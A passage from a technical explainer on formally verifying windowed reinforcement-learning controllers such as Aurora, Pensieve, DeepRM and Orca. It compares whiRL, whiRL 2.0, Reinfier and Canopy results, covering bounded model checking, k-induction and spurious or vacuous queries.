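| 2. The rate eventually rises | Excellent | A loop in which every output is 0 or negative | Counterexample at k = 2 | Seconds |
| 3. The rate falls | Heavy loss | A single output that is 0 or positive | Counterexample at k = 1 | Seconds |
| 4. The rate eventually falls | Heavy loss | A loop in which every output is 0 or positive | No counterexample for k up to 8, no answer for 9 and 10 | Seconds for k up to 3, minutes up to 6, hours for 7 and 8, then a timeout after 24 hours |

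Eliyahu and colleagues ran all of this on a single processor thread. They also repeated the checks during training. Requirements 1 and 4 already held after the first of seven training episodes, but 2 and 3 failed throughout, so more training of the same kind would probably not have helped.

They concede that the bounds are fairly ad hoc. Capping the latency ratio at 1.01 leaves a narrow range. Jay and colleagues estimate that packet processing alone adds around 1 millisecond of noise in their emulated networks. That is more than 3% of the latency on a 30-millisecond path, so even an idle link may fail to count as excellent in some intervals. The UNSAT results for requirements 1 and 4 cover every window inside the ranges, realizable or not, but don't cover windows just outside them.

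### Could a real link produce the counterexamples?

Requirement 2 fails because of a loop in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate under excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum and stays there. Eliyahu and colleagues don't list the numbers in the window, so we can't put them into the equation for latency. But a sender that is alone on a real link with steady latency, and sends well below capacity, will certainly produce a window in which every interval has a gradient of 0, a latency ratio of 1 and a sending ratio of 1. These measurements stay the same when the sender lowers its rate, because it is still well below capacity. If the network's output for this window is negative, the rate will fall all the way to the minimum, so the violation can happen on a real link.

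Under excellent conditions, a window that contains the same entry ten times can follow itself, so it forms a loop on its own. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its inputs, so if it were negative for one of these windows and positive for another, it would be exactly 0 for some window in between. That window would violate requirement 1, but whiRL found no such violation. The output must therefore have the same sign for all of these windows, including the idle link's window.

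Whether the sign of the output can be inferred depends on what counts as a loop when k = 2. In the formula that Eliyahu and colleagues give for loops, the last of the k states must equal an earlier one. With k = 2 the two states are then identical, so the counterexample is a constant window with a negative output. This means that the retrained Aurora lowers its rate on every perfectly steady, uncongested link, and the violation is real even if the solver returned a window that no link could produce. Their description of loops of length 2 could also be read as allowing two alternating windows. In that case the argument doesn't determine the sign, but running the network once on the idle link's window would.

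Amir and colleagues later reported a proof that Aurora does eventually raise its rate under these conditions. This and the earlier result can't both be true of the same network, but the two sets of experiments may have used different networks. Amir and colleagues describe one hidden layer of 48 neurons, while the original network had two layers with 48 neurons in total.

Requirement 1 is also weaker than it sounds, because it rules out only an output of exactly 0 throughout a loop. A controller that lowers its rate by a millionth in every interval satisfies it, and so does one that behaves as in the counterexample to requirement 2.

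A counterexample to requirement 3 needs only a single window, so the transition relation isn't used and only the free start can make the counterexample spurious. In the window that whiRL returned, loss was high and fluctuated from interval to interval, and the network output 0, which leaves the rate unchanged. Amir and colleagues found the same dependence on fluctuation in some of their retrained copies, where the highest sending ratio was at least twice the lowest in every violating window they obtained. In other copies, only the absolute size of the ratios mattered.

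Steady heavy loss can fill the window even when Aurora reacts correctly throughout, because the policy changes its rate in small steps. Suppose a sender is using a link fully when the capacity drops by 60%. The sending ratio jumps to 2.5. If Aurora responds with an output of −1 each time, nine reductions bring the ratio down to 2.0, so all ten entries are at least 2.

Aurora would need an output of 40 to double the sending ratio by its own action in one interval, so a twofold change normally has to come from the link. Jay and colleagues tested Aurora on a link whose capacity alternated between 20 and 40 megabits per second, where a sender at 80 would record sending ratios of 4 and 2. The counterexample is therefore plausible for a mobile connection or a path with strong competing traffic, provided the rate is already far too high. It is much less plausible for one sender on a link of constant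 capacity, the setting in which Aurora trained. The counterexample's latency entries would also have to be plausible.

Training also helps to explain why the policy fails here. In the simulator of Jay and colleagues, random loss was at most 5%, which gives a sending ratio of about 1.05, so only congestion could produce a ratio of 2. Buffers held at least 2 packets and links carried at most 500 packets per second, so a full buffer added at least about 4 milliseconds of latency. That is within 1% of the minimum latency only if the minimum is at least 400 milliseconds. Heavy loss with almost no extra latency must therefore have been rare in training, so the policy had little opportunity to learn how to respond to it.

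Requirement 4 applies to exactly the same states as requirement 3 (heavy loss, low latency, and an output that is 0 or positive). Without the shift constraint, the solver could therefore violate requirement 4 too, by repeating the window that violates requirement 3. With the constraint, the fluctuating entries move one place at each step, and in every loop whiRL could examine, at least one of the resulting windows makes Aurora lower its rate.

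Because the window may start with any content, this result covers every loop up to that length, including loops that real measurements could form. It doesn't cover runs that never repeat, and Eliyahu and colleagues state that their method can't detect violations in such runs. This is a serious limitation for a policy whose inputs are real numbers, because 30 measurements will seldom return to exactly the same values. A sender could hold its rate through hours of heavy loss without ever forming a loop. Amir and colleagues later addressed this with k-induction, which doesn't need a loop.

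## Pensieve: a download history that starts empty

Eliyahu and colleagues let Aurora's window start with any content. For the video streamer Pensieve, they chose a reset start, in which every run begins just after the first piece of a video has arrived and the rest of the history is zeros. This excludes most impossible histories, but also nearly every history that occurs in the middle of a video.

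### What Pensieve measures and what it decides

A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of about four seconds and stores each chunk at several bitrates. The player downloads the chunks one by one into a buffer and plays them from there. A higher bitrate gives a better picture but a larger chunk, and if the buffer empties before the next chunk arrives, the video stalls. In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) trained a policy to choose each chunk's bitrate. Their test video has 48 chunks and six bitrates: 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 and 4,300 kilobits per second. At these nominal rates, a four-second chunk holds between 1,200 and 17,200 kilobits.

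After each download, the policy receives 25 numbers:

- the bitrate of the last chunk (1 number)
- the buffer, in seconds of unwatched video (1)
- the network throughput during each of the last eight downloads (8)
- the duration of each of those downloads (8)
- the size of the next chunk at each bitrate (6)
- the number of chunks left in the video (1)

The window therefore has eight entries, each with a throughput and a download time.

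The buffer follows a simple rule in the simulator that Mao and colleagues used for training. If it holds b seconds and the next download takes τ seconds, it afterwards holds

b' = max(b − τ, 0) + 4

as long as there is room for another chunk. The video stalls if τ is greater than b. Since each download adds four seconds, the buffer never holds less than that when the policy makes a decision.

### A reset start and a counter

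whiRL's transition relation for Pensieve has four conditions. Both histories move by one place, the number of chunks left falls by one, the last bitrate equals the policy's latest choice, and the newest throughput has to fit the size of the chunk that the policy chose.

No state can recur because the counter keeps falling, so Eliyahu and colleagues use bounded liveness here and look for runs with k successive bad states.

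None of the four conditions concerns the buffer. As described, the encoding lets the solver pick a new buffer level at every step, within the requirement's limits. It could put 60 seconds into the buffer after two downloads, although two chunks contain only eight seconds of video. The actual rule for updating the buffer would be easy to add, because its maximum splits into two linear cases, as ReLU does.

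In the start set, the player has downloaded one chunk at the default bitrate, the second lowest, and all older history entries are 0. The solver can therefore choose at most two history numbers in the first state instead of sixteen. This probably helps explain why the longest Pensieve queries took about an hour, while Aurora's fourth requirement took hours at similar depths, even though Pensieve's network has 384 neurons, eight times as many as Aurora's.

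Whether these starts are realizable depends on what the software writes into the empty places. Mao and colleagues describe the inputs but give no rule for this. The published code for Pensieve has separate scripts for training in the simulator, testing there, and serving bitrate choices to a real browser, and each would have to begin with the same zeros and the same default bitrate. Eliyahu and colleagues trained their network following that code and may well have taken the start from it too, but they don't demonstrate the match, so an engineer should check this assumption in the script that actually runs. If a server can restart in the middle of a video with an empty history, for example, the start set excludes real starts with a zero-filled window, 30 seconds in the buffer and 20 chunks left.

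If the zeros are read as measurements, they contradict each other, because a throughput of 0 means a dead connection and a download time of 0 means an infinitely fast one. The policy can at least distinguish this padding from real data, since no completed download takes zero seconds. But a requirement stated in terms of download times also applies to the padding unless it explicitly excludes it.

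### How much of a video the queries reach

Write τ₁ for the download time of the first chunk, τ₂ for the next, and so on. The history of download times then fills up as follows:

- State 1: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, τ₁
- State 2: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, τ₁, τ₂
- State 8: τ₁, τ₂, τ₃, τ₄, τ₅, τ₆, τ₇, τ₈

The k-th state holds k real entries, so the window is first full at k = 8, the largest depth Eliyahu and colleagues tried. In the 48-chunk test video, the policy makes 47 decisions after the first chunk, seven with a partly empty window and 40 with a full one. A query with k = 8 reaches only one of those 40.

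Consider a viewer who has been watching at 4,300 kilobits per second for several minutes. Each chunk takes 2 seconds to download, which means a throughput of 8,600 kilobits per second, and the buffer holds 20 seconds. Then the connection slows to a tenth of its speed, and the next chunk takes 20 seconds. The policy now sees the download times

2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 20

with 4 seconds left in the buffer. If it requests the highest bitrate again, the video will stall for 16 seconds. A chunk at 750 would arrive in 3.5 seconds. This is exactly the kind of decision for which a player needs a good policy, but no query contains it. Whenever a queried window is full, its oldest entry is the first chunk of the video, downloaded at 750, whereas all eight entries here are chunks at 4,300. The requirements also describe runs in which every download was fast or every download was slow, so they exclude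 mixtures even where the start set would allow them.

### Two requirements and their results

Under the good-conditions requirement, Pensieve should not stay at the lowest bitrate while chunks arrive quickly. A run of k states violates it if, in every state, the buffer holds at least 4 seconds of video, past downloads took less than 4 seconds, and the policy chooses the lowest bitrate, 300 kbps. whiRL found such a run for every k from 2 to 8. Each run represents a video of k + 1 chunks in which every chunk after the first has the lowest bitrate.

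The poor-conditions requirement is that Pensieve should not keep choosing higher bitrates while chunks arrive slowly. A violating run has a buffer of exactly 4 seconds in every state, past downloads that took longer than 4 seconds, and a chosen bitrate above 300 each time. whiRL found no such run for k from 2 to 8. The searches took from a few seconds at k = 2 to roughly an hour at k = 8.

How much the larger depths add depends on the counter of remaining chunks. A violating run must be bad in every state, so its first two states form a violating run of length 2. If the start set allows any number of remaining chunks, UNSAT at k = 2 therefore implies UNSAT at every greater depth, and the hour spent on k = 8 added no information. The result would also show only that at least one of the first two decisions is for the lowest bitrate. A policy that chose 300 in its second decision and 4,300 in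 the other seven would pass.

But the counterexamples suggest that the counter starts at k, since a run of k states represents a video of exactly k + 1 chunks. If so, each depth concerns a different video, and a result at one depth doesn't imply a result at another. The queries would then cover complete videos of 12 to 36 seconds, but not even the opening of a longer one. The test video has 47 chunks left after the first download, and that input value would not appear in any of the queries.

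The absence of violations under poor conditions is plausible in any case. The first chunk is about 3,000 kilobits, so if it takes more than 4 seconds to download, the throughput is below 750 kilobits per second. Only the lowest of the six bitrates is sustainable at that speed, and the first measurement is enough to show this.

The UNSAT result also applies only to a policy that always picks the bitrate with the highest output. Pensieve's original network produces a probability for each bitrate, which whiRL can't handle, so Eliyahu and colleagues trained a deterministic version. If a deployed player instead samples from these probabilities, and the lowest bitrate has a 60% probability each time, there is a 16% chance that two choices in a row will both be above the lowest bitrate.

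For the good-conditions violations, the empty starting history is a minor concern, provided the software really begins with zeros. The missing buffer rule is more serious. On a real run, the buffer in state 2 must hold between 4 and 8 seconds, and the download times determine later levels. One can check a counterexample by computing these levels and running the network on them.

The requirement may also be too strict. At the lowest bitrate, a chunk arrives in under 4 seconds on any connection faster than 300 kilobits per second. On a 400 kilobit-per-second connection it takes 3 seconds, which counts as good conditions, but a chunk at the 750 kilobit-per-second bitrate would take 7.5 seconds. If the connection slows to 400 after the first chunk, Pensieve is right to stay at the lowest bitrate. This can't happen on a steady connection, because the first chunk, at a bitrate of 750, also arrived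 in under 4 seconds. Eliyahu and colleagues report that, based on the inputs in their counterexamples, Pensieve could and should have chosen higher bitrates. That suggests the connections were faster, although the definition doesn't guarantee it.

They suspect that the policy is so cautious because training penalized stalls heavily. The simplest reward formula of Mao and colleagues adds up the bitrates in megabits per second, then subtracts the size of every change in bitrate and 4.3 for each second of stalling. Over eight further chunks, staying at the default earns 8 × 0.75 = 6. Dropping to the lowest bitrate earns 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, minus 0.45 for the change, or 1.95. Dropping therefore gives a higher reward only if it prevents more than about 0.94 seconds of stalling. A policy that drops on a reliably fast connection loses reward, so the penalty explains the behaviour only if the policy overestimates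 the risk of stalling.

### A condition that the zeros may contradict

In the first state, seven of the eight download times are 0. If the poor-conditions query required all eight to exceed 4 seconds, no start state could satisfy it. No run could then be bad, so the solver would return UNSAT at every depth regardless of the network. Such a result is called vacuous because it is logically correct but contains no information about the policy.

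The good-conditions requirement would be unaffected, because a download time of 0 is below 4 and the seven zeros would count as very fast downloads. A query that applied both conditions to all eight places could therefore produce the published pattern, with violations under good conditions and none under poor ones. A sensible query that applied them only to the real entries could produce the same pattern if the policy is cautious.

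Eliyahu and colleagues write only that past download times are longer than a chunk's duration, which fits both readings of the queries. A solver should detect immediately that one input can't be both 0 and greater than 4, so an hour-long run would be strong evidence against a vacuous query. But the paper gives a single range of run times for the two requirements, and the hour-long run may have been for the other requirement.

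Their tests during training don't show whether the query is vacuous either. They trained Pensieve for ten episodes and found that the requirement that held at the end already held very early on. A policy may well learn quickly to avoid stalls, but a vacuous query would have returned UNSAT even before training.

To test whether the original result is vacuous, one can remove the condition on the policy's choice and keep everything else. The query then checks only whether a run with slow downloads exists, so it should return SAT. If it returns UNSAT, the original result is vacuous because the encoding allows no such run. The same test is worth running on any query that combines a padded history with a condition on past measurements.

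Amir and colleagues later used k-induction to prove a related requirement in which all eight places hold download times of at least 4 seconds. That query includes slow downloads, so the zeros can't make it vacuous. But their output condition excludes only the highest bitrate. A policy that always chose 2,850 would satisfy it and still violate the 2021 poor-conditions requirement, so the proof doesn't show that the earlier result was informative.

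### Download time multiplied by throughput

Each real entry of the history also has to obey an equation:

throughput × download time = chunk size

This equation multiplies two variables, download time and throughput, which is the same obstacle as in Aurora's latency equation. Leaving both free would allow histories that cannot occur. For example, a download time of 1 second and a throughput of 100 kilobits per second imply a chunk of 100 kilobits, a twelfth of the size of the smallest chunk in the test video. Any violation that relied on such an entry would be spurious.

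Three successive encodings avoided the product by fixing numbers in advance:

| Encoding | Treatment of the product | Choice that counts as bad under poor conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazak and colleagues | 160 fixed download histories, each with a realistic range of throughputs | Anything but the lowest bitrate, in a single decision | Violated |
| Eliyahu and colleagues | One of the two quantities fixed | Anything above the lowest bitrate, in all k decisions | No violation for k from 2 to 8 |
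| Amir and colleagues | All eight download times equal, from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, with throughput computed from them | The highest bitrate | Proved |

If a query fixes the download times and computes the throughputs exactly, every entry satisfies the equation, so the workaround can't create the impossible entries described above. However, it can miss violations at the values it leaves out. Kazak and colleagues acknowledge that their 160 histories are not exhaustive, but a sample is enough for their purpose, which was to find counterexamples. They found violations of both their requirements, and each query took about 40 seconds. In 55 of the counterexamples for good conditions, the policy chose the lowest bitrate where it should have chosen the highest.

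Their poor-conditions violation has a different weakness, which is that the query assumed a buffer of less than 4 seconds. That can't occur at a decision in the simulator, because a new chunk has just arrived. A real player may measure slightly less than 4 seconds, since the video keeps playing while the request travels to the server, but a nearly empty buffer at that moment is spurious. The 2021 query used exactly 4 seconds, which is what the buffer rule gives whenever a download outlasts the buffer, so omitting the rule does no harm there.

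Gaps between the fixed values matter more for a proof. Amir and colleagues' grid has 111 download times, and each query uses the same time for all eight entries. The grid therefore leaves out any history in which one download took 5 seconds and the next took 12. Strictly speaking, it also leaves out the history in which every download took 4.05 seconds, because that time falls between two grid values.

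Equal download times also imply an unusual network, one whose throughput rises with the bitrate the policy chooses. If chunks at 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second both take 5 seconds to download, the throughput must be 240 kilobits per second for the first and 3,440 for the second, a fourteenfold increase. On a steady connection of 500 kilobits per second, chunks at 750 take 6 seconds and chunks at 1,200 take 9.6. A policy that alternated between these two bitrates would stall repeatedly, but a query with equal download times would exclude that run. Fixing the throughput instead would include it but exclude every connection whose speed changes. Eliyahu and colleagues don't specify which of the two quantities they fixed, or at what values, so this is another reason it is uncertain which cases their UNSAT results cover.

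Using intervals would also cover the download times between grid points. For a chunk of 3,000 kilobits and a download time between 4.0 and 4.1 seconds, the throughput is between about 732 and 750 kilobits per second. A query can use linear constraints to let both quantities vary independently within these limits. This allows some pairs whose product differs slightly from 3,000 kilobits, so a violation might be spurious, but an UNSAT result rules out violations for every download time in the interval. For histories with equal download times, 110 such queries would cover the whole range from 4 to 15 seconds. Histories that mix fast and slow downloads would need a separate query for each combination of intervals, which is 110⁸ queries for eight entries.

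## Proofs for runs of any length that begin from an arbitrary window

Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora for at most ten decisions, which span one second at intervals of 100 milliseconds. Much longer queries are too slow. k-induction can prove a requirement for runs of any length with only a few copies of the policy, but its main query has to begin from an arbitrary state, and therefore from an arbitrary window. Amir and colleagues applied k-induction to Aurora and Pensieve in 2021 with their tool whiRL 2.0.

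### The two halves of an induction

Take a safety requirement, such as the invented vehicle's requirement never to reach position 10. A run that violates it has a first bad state. Either this is one of the first k states of the run, or k good states come directly before it. Two queries therefore cover every possible violation. The base case is ordinary bounded model checking over the first k states. The inductive step searches for k good states followed by a bad one:

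∃ x₁, …, xₖ₊₁ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬B(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ) ∧ B(xₖ₊₁)

If both queries return UNSAT, the requirement holds for runs of any length.

The start set I appears only in the base case. In the inductive step, x₁ may be the 900th state of a run, when the window contains whatever the environment has produced by then. Allowing only windows that can actually occur would require working out which states the system can reach, which is often harder than the original problem. The inductive step therefore allows every state as x₁, so the memory can start with any contents. An UNSAT result is still sound because the allowed states include all the reachable ones. A SAT result may be spurious because the solver may have picked a state that no run reaches.

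For the vehicle, the query is SAT with k = 1 and UNSAT with k = 2. With k = 1, the solver can choose the window (10, 8), which no real run contains. Position 8 is a good state, the policy doesn't brake, and the next position is 10. With k = 2, a collision in the third state requires that in the second state the vehicle is at 8 or beyond and has not stopped. It must then have moved in the previous step too, so the two positions in the second window are 2 apart. The policy therefore computes d = 2 and brakes, whichever first window the solver chooses.

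Only the base case remains. It covers two states and is the only part of the proof affected by the code that pads the first window. If the older entry of that window is the true previous position or 0, neither state is bad and the proof is complete. If the software copies the first observation, the vehicle goes from (8, 8) to position 10 in its second state, and the base case returns this real collision.

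The inductive step requires the first k states to be good, so it also excludes some invented runs that a bounded query can't. Suppose the vehicle must stay below 9. From a free start, a bounded query of two or more states always finds the run that begins at 7 with a previous reading of 10 and moves to 9. The inductive step with k = 2 excludes this run because its second state is already bad. The step returns UNSAT for the same reason as before.

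A larger k helps here because the shift constraint replaces the invented entry with a position from the run itself, but it isn't always enough. If the model contains a loop of good states that can't be reached from any real start, and one of those states can lead to a bad one, the solver can repeat the loop as often as k requires, so the query returns SAT at every depth. A hidden state can also carry an impossible first value through all k copies, so a recurrent policy may need an invariant as well.

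### Why Aurora's start set drops out

For a liveness requirement, a single query is enough. If G(x) is true when x is a good state, it reads:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

UNSAT means that any k consecutive states include a good one, wherever in a run they occur. This is stronger than liveness, which has no deadline. It also covers runs that never repeat a state, which the loop search of Eliyahu and colleagues could not. SAT alone is inconclusive, since the run might reach a good state one step later.

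In Aurora's encoding, every state is a permitted start, so the condition I(x₁) would always be true and leaving it out admits no extra runs. The solver may still return a spurious run, because the window can contain contradictory measurements and the new measurements are free, but the bounded queries have the same weakness. Pensieve's runs began with a nearly empty history, so leaving out the start condition does change the query: it also admits runs that start with a full window from the middle of a video.

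Induction is unnecessary for verifying a safety requirement on Aurora. If every state is a possible initial state, a single bad state is already a violating run, so a query about one decision is enough to prove or refute the requirement. This is why both of whiRL 2.0's induction proofs for Aurora concern liveness.

whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two methods. For each k it first runs bounded model checking, and a SAT answer there refutes the requirement. Otherwise it runs the induction query, and an UNSAT answer there proves the requirement. If neither query is conclusive, it raises k by one and continues until it runs out of time. Shift constraints connect the windows of neighbouring copies, so a query with five copies of Aurora has 42 free numbers instead of 150.

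Amir and colleagues report that whiRL 2.0, running on a six-core desktop computer, proved within a few seconds, at k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate under excellent conditions. The proof that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. If the second result is right, Aurora lowers its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions under heavy loss, so no loop of any length can violate the requirement, including loops of the lengths at which the original whiRL timed out.

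### Three sets of results for the same requirements

Eliyahu and colleagues had already found a counterexample to eventual increase. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, later checked the same requirements with their own tool, Reinfier, and arrived at a third combination of answers:

| Requirement | Eliyahu and colleagues | Amir and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
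|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent conditions: the rate eventually changes | No counterexample for k up to 10 | Not reported | Proved |
| Excellent conditions: the rate eventually rises | Counterexample at k = 2 | Proved at k = 2 | Violated |
| Heavy loss: the rate eventually falls | No counterexample for k up to 8 | Proved at k = 5 | Violated |

Under these formulas, the two 2021 results on eventual increase cannot both be correct. For k = 2, the loop search looks for two states that are not good, with T(x₁, x₂) and x₂ = x₁. The induction query is the same but drops the condition x₂ = x₁, so any loop the search finds also satisfies the induction query. Repeating the loop satisfies the induction query for every larger k too, so if the loop exists, whiRL 2.0 should never have returned UNSAT.

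Different ranges are an unlikely explanation. The appendix to Amir and colleagues' paper allows latency gradients from −ε to ε and latency ratios from 1 to 1 + ε, but it doesn't give a value for ε. A small enough ε could exclude the windows that whiRL found. However, the main text describes the requirement as the one formulated earlier, where ε was 0.01.

The remaining explanations are a different network or a mistake. The networks may differ, since Amir and colleagues describe one hidden layer and the original Aurora had two. But they also say that whiRL had been unable to verify their two liveness requirements. That description fits eventual change and eventual decrease, but not eventual increase, which whiRL had refuted. Slides from their October 2021 talk list eventual change and eventual increase separately. The slides show k = 1 next to an immediate decrease under poor conditions, which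 the talk calls violated, and k = 2 next to eventual increase, which was probably violated too. The proof may have been of eventual change, a much weaker requirement, although the paper's appendix explicitly requires an output greater than 0.

Running the network once on the idle link's window could narrow this down, because eventual increase fails if the output is 0 or negative. The archive *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021) contains the code and the original experiments. Until someone repeats them, the refutation is safer to rely on. Two tools reported it, and anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, whereas trusting an UNSAT answer depends on the encoding being correct.

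The results on eventual decrease are also in doubt. According to Yang and colleagues, the whiRL team confirmed a mistake after hearing about the different result. Yang and colleagues attribute the mistake to an incorrect encoding of the requirement but don't specify the error. The mistake undermines the search up to k = 8, and probably the 4.5-hour proof too, since whiRL 2.0 checked the same requirement and built on the same code.

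Yet Reinfier's answer is not conclusive by itself. Its search begins at depth 1, where "eventually lowers its rate" means the same as "lowers its rate now", and Eliyahu and colleagues had already shown that the immediate requirement fails. Yang and colleagues don't report the depth of their counterexample. To measure how severe the loss must be before each requirement holds, they raised the lower limit on the sending ratios while keeping the upper limit at 100. Immediate and eventual decrease both began to hold at a lower limit of 50.11. Queries at depth 1 would produce this agreement, but longer queries might too.

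Running the network could answer much of this question, too. One could test windows with steady loss and pairs of windows in which the sending ratio alternates, say between 2 and 4. If the output is 0 or positive for both windows of a pair, they form a loop that violates eventual decrease. Fluctuating loss is more promising. A range from 50.11 to 100 allows the highest ratio to be just under twice the lowest, and in some of the copies of Aurora that Amir and colleagues retrained, the highest ratio was at least twice the lowest in every violation.

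### How Reinfier writes a query, and what its thresholds mean

Yang and colleagues cite the mistake in whiRL as a reason to use a simpler notation. whiRL's users program the constraints through the solver's interface, whereas Reinfier provides a small language called DRLP, modelled on Python. A DRLP script has one part for the conditions on inputs and transitions and another for the expected outputs. In the script, x[i] and y[i] stand for the input and output of copy i, so a short loop can express the shift constraint for all neighbouring copies.

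Reinfier then unrolls the network and passes the query to existing verifiers, including Marabou. For an induction, it builds k + 1 copies of the network, leaves out the initial condition, assumes the requirement holds in the first k copies and checks it in the last. The queries are the same as before, but the script is more readable, which makes a wrong sign easier to spot. The user still has to choose a depth that suits the requirement.

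whiRL 2.0 has a search for thresholds much like the one that produced 50.11. The user sets an upper limit P on the sending ratio, and the tool looks for the smallest L such that Aurora lowers its rate whenever all ten ratios lie between L and P. Each query halves the remaining interval. With P = 100, seven halvings locate L to within 1, and the whole search takes seconds because every query concerns only one decision.

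Amir and colleagues call these ranges invariants, but an invariant has to contain every starting state. Aurora may start in any state, so its only invariant is the set of all states. The encoding also doesn't keep the next sending ratio between L and P. The thresholds are guarantees about single decisions, and they apply as long as the measurements stay in range.

### The assumptions behind the Pensieve proof

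Amir and colleagues proved a requirement for Pensieve about poor network conditions. The proof used k = 1, took about 20 minutes, and held "under certain, realistic, assumptions". A footnote gives two of them: a chunk contains 4 seconds of video, and each download takes between 4 and 15 seconds. The assumptions in the appendix are more restrictive. All eight download times are equal and lie on the 0.1-second grid, and only the highest bitrate counts as a bad choice. The buffer holds exactly 4 seconds of video, and the last chunk had the second-lowest bitrate. The number of remaining chunks can take any value in its range.

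At k = 1, the induction query contains one copy of the network and no transition, so the shift constraint doesn't apply. The proof consists of 111 checks, one per download time, each covering a single decision and taking about 11 seconds. If no state that meets the assumptions is bad, then no run whose states all meet them can contain a bad state, whatever its length.

The query includes full histories and any number of remaining chunks, so it covers decisions in the middle of a long video. Starting from a reset, as before, excluded these. However, the query fixes the last bitrate at the second-lowest. The result therefore holds for videos of any length, but only for decisions that directly follow a chunk at that bitrate. If Pensieve reacts to slow downloads by switching to the lowest bitrate, as it should, the next state falls outside the proof.

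The other assumptions are just as restrictive. In the test video of Mao and colleagues, a chunk at that bitrate holds about 3,000 kilobits, so download times of 4 to 15 seconds correspond to connection speeds of 200 to 750 kilobits per second. The proof shows only that Pensieve doesn't request video at 4,300 kilobits per second over such a connection.

### Leaving old measurements free

An induction leaves the whole first window free because its contents are unknown. whiRL 2.0 can also free selected inputs in every copy of the network to check whether the requirement depends on them. Amir and colleagues call this input abstraction. In their Aurora example, the query keeps its conditions on the five newest intervals and lets the 15 numbers from the five oldest take any value. If the answer is UNSAT, the requirement holds whatever those numbers are, though they may still affect the network's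 output.

A SAT answer may be spurious, because the solver can combine recent measurements with older ones that could not have preceded them. For the vehicle, freeing the older of the two positions allows the window (10, 8) again. Queries over several steps are even less constrained. Amir and colleagues define one simplified state as able to follow another if some values of the missing inputs would make the step possible. The shift constraint therefore applies to a measurement while it is among the five newest, and afterwards the solver may give it a new value at every step. For five copies of Aurora, this raises the count of free numbers from 42 to 102.

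The Aurora example is only an illustration. Amir and colleagues used abstraction for Pensieve and for DeepRM, a policy that schedules jobs in a computing cluster. For DeepRM, they placed no constraints on the inputs that describe how busy the cluster is, and proved within seconds that, with five identical jobs in the queue, the network always prefers starting the second job to waiting. Eliyahu and colleagues had found cases in which DeepRM tried to start jobs on a full cluster. The proof showed that it always does this when the queue holds five identical jobs.

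Some evidence suggests that old measurements often matter little. Aurora's designers found that a version with a window of two eventually earned about the same reward as the version with ten. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, tested this on a control task in which a hidden quantity influences an observed one. Some agents received only the current observation, while others received the last 32, which contain enough information to estimate the hidden quantity. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with five repetitions per setting.

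The extra observations made almost no difference. At one training setting, the median cost was 0.3175 without the window and 0.3165 with it, and at another it was 0.2338 without and 0.2265 with. No agent with 32 observations did better than the best linear policy without memory, which has a cost of 0.2196. A controller that makes ideal use of the past has a cost of 0.1989. The agents' performance depended instead on how far the learning algorithm looked ahead before relying on its own estimates of future cost. Gözel adds that an earlier implementation showed a benefit from the window after shorter training, so the finding may not carry over to other software.

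If a trained policy makes little use of its older observations, a query that leaves them free has a good chance of returning UNSAT. But Gözel measured costs over typical runs, while a verifier searches every window within the bounds. Two policies can have the same average cost even though one still responds to an observation from 30 steps ago, and that response may be large for values that never came up in training. An engineer who sets the old inputs to zero because they seem unused would exclude nearly every real window and could miss a violation. Leaving them free avoids that risk but produces some spurious counterexamples.

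## Checking one decision over a range of histories: Canopy and symbolic properties

A query about a single decision can also cover many histories, because a windowed policy receives its history as part of its input. Such a query needs no transition relation or shift constraint. Every assumption about the past goes into P, the condition on the input. The simplest choice for P is a box, which gives each input its own range and allows every combination of values in those ranges.

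Dethise, Canini and Narodytska (2021), in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, used boxes to study Pensieve. In one experiment they let one group of inputs take any value in its range, fixed the rest, and checked whether the most probable bitrate could change. Varying the throughputs could change it in both situations they tried, while varying the chunk sizes could not change it in either. They call throughput, download time and the previous bitrate "co-dependent", but the query doesn't require these inputs to be consistent, so the altered throughputs can contradict the fixed download times. That is appropriate because the experiment concerns faulty measurements, which need not be consistent with each other. They also proved that if the four most recent throughputs are 1,200 kilobits per second, Pensieve never ranks the 1,200 bitrate highest, whatever the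 other 21 inputs are.

### Orca's inputs and Canopy's boxes

Orca is a congestion controller that combines a hand-written algorithm with a neural network. The algorithm, TCP Cubic, continually adjusts the amount of data that may be in transit without an acknowledgement. Engineers call this amount the congestion window, but it has nothing to do with a window of observations, so "data limit" is clearer here. At regular intervals, the network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and Orca sets the data limit to

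2²ᵃ × Cubic's limit

The network can therefore cut Cubic's limit to a quarter or raise it fourfold.

In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) describe the network's input as the observations from the past k steps. Each observation contains six statistics: average throughput, loss rate, average queueing delay (the time packets wait in buffers), the number of acknowledgements, the time since the last report, and a smoothed round-trip time. They found that random noise of up to 5% in the delay measurements could make Orca leave much of a link unused. To address this, they developed a training method that checks the network against a set of histories at every step and rewards it for passing. They first called the method C3 and now call it *Canopy*. The figures below come from the C3 version.

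Canopy works with three properties:

- Large delay: if every delay in the window is between 0.75 and 1 on a normalized scale, the data limit must not rise.
- Small delay: if every delay is between 0 and 0.25, the data limit must not fall.
- Noise: if the measured delays change by up to 5%, the data limit must change by no more than 1%.

The verifier applies these properties at one moment in a running connection. It replaces each delay in the window with a range and keeps the measured values of the other five statistics, so the set of histories is a box in the delays and a single point in the other statistics. The measured values are consistent with each other because they come from one run, but delays taken from the ranges may not be consistent with them.

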